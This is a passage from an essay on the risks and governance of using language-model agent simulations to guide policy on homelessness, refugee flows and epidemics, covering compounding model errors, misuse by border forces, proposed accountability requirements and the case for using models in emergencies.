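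*What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses language models at several linked steps in a study of homelessness. A language model wrote 170 dilemmas for a charity, each with four possible policies, and six language models chose among them. To test a chosen policy, the researchers had the language model rewrite the rules that govern simulated homeless people in Barcelona, then ran the simulation. If a language model overestimates how well job training works, it may both choose training and write rules that make the simulated people respond well to it. Local experts from three of the study's four cities ranked some of the policies, which is a useful outside check on the choices but does not test how the simulated people respond.

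Albrecht proposes a similar chain of models for refugees. UNHCR's Project Jetson used predictive methods to anticipate displacement in Somalia, and Albrecht would simulate the people it expects to be displaced and ask them where they would go. An error in the first forecast would then affect who is simulated, and the agency would have no answers from real travellers to compare with the simulated ones.

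Forecasts can also change the behaviour they describe. The Imperial report was meant to change behaviour, but the effect can also be harmful. If a neighbouring government reads that two million people will arrive, it may close the border, and families who expect that may leave early. With simulated opinions the effect is slower. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), the political communication researcher Jennifer Stromer-Galley worries that politicians will ask an AI what the public thinks and then repeat the answer to the public, which may come to believe it.

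### A map for aid workers and border guards

An aid agency could use Flee's simulations of where refugees will go to decide where to put water and tents, but a border force could use the same output to decide where to put patrols. Luo and colleagues give the example of a simulated immigrant population, which a government could use to test support with housing and jobs or to find the most effective way of deporting people. They warn of this danger but do not report a case of it.

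Unlike the other risks, misuse becomes a greater risk as models become more accurate. It also complicates the usual advice to publish everything. Homecoming's code is already private because of the war, and Li and colleagues' stadium simulation shows where crowds would collide in a bomb threat, which would help an attacker as well as the stewards.

### Four conditions for using a simulation

Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose four requirements that limit when simulations with language-model agents may inform important decisions.

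The people being simulated should help choose the scenarios, the outcomes and the assumptions about behaviour before anyone builds the model. Asking them to comment on finished results is not enough. They should also receive the results in plain language and have a formal way to contest them.

The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, who picked the scenarios and who checked the simulation, so that someone is accountable for each choice. Otherwise, people harmed by a policy may be unable to use anti-discrimination laws, which require them to trace the decision to someone.

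The body that commissions a simulation should not control its validation. For marginalised groups, Luo and colleagues also want modellers to compare the results with what the community reports, because past records may reflect discrimination. If modellers cannot do this, they should leave the group out and say so prominently.

Developers should publish a report on how they built and tested the simulation and who should interpret it. They should update the report with the successes and failures of each use.

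Luo and colleagues go too far in treating any gap between the model and a community's own account as a failure of the model. People can also be wrong about what they will do, like the Ukrainians who planned to stay abroad but went back within a year. A gap is a good reason to investigate, since either the model or the community may be wrong.

### What is possible in a few days

The requirements are reasonable for a slow crisis. A labour ministry that is planning for job losses from AI over several years has time to meet all of them. An emergency is harder:

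| Requirement | Possible within days? | What would help beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named people responsible for each choice | Yes | A standard form |
| Published report | Yes, a short one | A template |
| Independent validation | Only partly | Open code and a second team that knows it |
| Taking part in the design | No | A standing panel and agreed scenarios |
| A way to contest the results | Mostly after the decision | A named body and a review date |

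Imperial was fairly open about its model. Its report listed the main assumptions, and the team released the code later. CWI noted that some other models in government briefings stayed closed. Independent testing took far longer. The study of CovidSim's inputs appeared in February 2021, 11 months after the lockdown.

Waiting for such a study would have been a serious mistake. With R at 2.4 and about 6.5 days between one infection and the next, cases double roughly every five days, so a 20-day review would have let infections grow about 16-fold. But a second team could have checked the 510,000 figure in minutes with the formula above and, if it already had the code, could have varied the main inputs within a day or two.

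Participation is the hardest requirement to meet, partly because of speed. Also, nobody knows exactly who will flee before a war starts, and asking a border town to help plan its own evacuation could prompt people to flee. Refugees from earlier wars in the region could join a standing panel and question the model's assumptions, such as whether families would leave older relatives behind. They would not represent everyone, but they would probably notice things that modellers miss.

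An agency that has to act before meeting the requirements could also put an expiry date on the simulation's results. After 30 days, for example, officials could no longer cite the figures unless someone had compared them with new data. This would not improve the first decision, but it would make it harder for an emergency guess to become the next model's baseline.

### Official and professional guidance

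Much of the British guidance covers analysis in general. In July 2025 the government issued a new edition of its handbook on the quality of analysis, the Government Analysis Function's *The Aqua Book* (2025). It is meant for anyone who commissions, uses, carries out or assures analysis, so it covers the officials who order a simulation as well as the modellers.

The public reports that Luo and colleagues want also have a precedent. After a 2013 review, the government encouraged departments to list the models critical to their work, and the Ministry of Defence published such a list for 2025. A list shows that a model exists, but not how well it works.

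Government Social Research's *GSR ethical assurance for social and behavioural research* includes informed consent and enabling participation among its six principles. These two are hard to apply to simulated people, because an agent cannot consent and usually nobody has asked the people it represents. British government statisticians set up a steering group on AI at the beginning of 2026, partly to find gaps in guidance, according to Government Analysis Function's *Supporting the adoption of AI in government statistics*.

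In May 2026, a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research published *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026). The task force judges simulated respondents the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys, and sees a serious threat to validity when researchers use them beyond clearly labelled pretests, pilots and exploratory work. It says researchers should always disclose which tasks they used AI for, how many humans answered, and how people checked the results. A poll of 1,000 simulated agents would therefore have to report that no humans answered it.

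Rothschild and colleagues also suspect that simulated answers are least accurate for the people who are most expensive to reach. If so, the method is weakest where it would save the most money, such as in surveys of refugees in a remote camp.

*Fake Plastic Voters*, by Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, offers rules for political parties that use simulated focus groups. In an interview with Karpas, Novelli accepts such groups for internal brainstorming but not for deciding whether to join an alliance. A planner could use a similar test based on how easily a decision can be reversed. Relying on a simulation to close a camp is much riskier than relying on one to order extra blankets.

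### The case for using a model anyway

The best defence of these models is that planning without them also has faults. Epstein argues that a planner without a written model still has one in mind, which nobody can inspect. Each mechanism described above can also work without a computer. An official's guess can become the baseline for the next plan, and a minister can present a political choice as expert advice.

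Expert judgement also has a poor record. Philip Tetlock, in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), scored tens of thousands of forecasts by 284 experts and found that simple statistical rules did better on average. Most of his questions were about events less unusual than a mass flight, and there is little reason to expect experts to do better on rarer ones. But poor expert forecasts do not show that simulations are better. An agency could compare the two by asking its staff and its modellers to register forecasts of the same arrivals before a crisis, then scoring both.

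Albrecht makes a humanitarian argument for simulated data. In a war zone or an epidemic, simulated answers may be the only ones available, and they "may be better than no data at all". Ordinary surveys also have problems, because interpreters are often untrained and people may distort their answers when they think the interviewer controls who gets food.

Whether simulated data are better than none depends on how wrong they are. Suppose an agency has 10,000 food parcels for two districts that need 10,000 between them. With no data, it sends 5,000 to each. Based on a simulation, it sends 8,000 to the first district and 2,000 to the second. If the first district really needs 8,000, using the simulation means 3,000 more people get a parcel. If it needs 6,000, the even split leaves 1,000 people without a parcel and the simulation leaves 2,000. The simulation helps only if the first district needs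 more than 6,500, and an agency with no other data cannot tell whether it does. The agency may also have more choices than Albrecht's comparison suggests. For example, an aid worker could telephone some of the more than one million refugees in Chad.

The Imperial report is a stronger example in defence of such models, because its case for acting would hold even if the inputs were badly wrong. Ferguson and colleagues projected that even under the best policy short of suppression, patients would need about eight times as many intensive-care beds as Britain could provide. If the virus had sent only a quarter as many people to intensive care as they assumed, hospitals would still have needed twice the beds they had. ABSCIM's scenarios for Ukraine differed by far less than the model's own error, so they could not have supported a decision in the same way.
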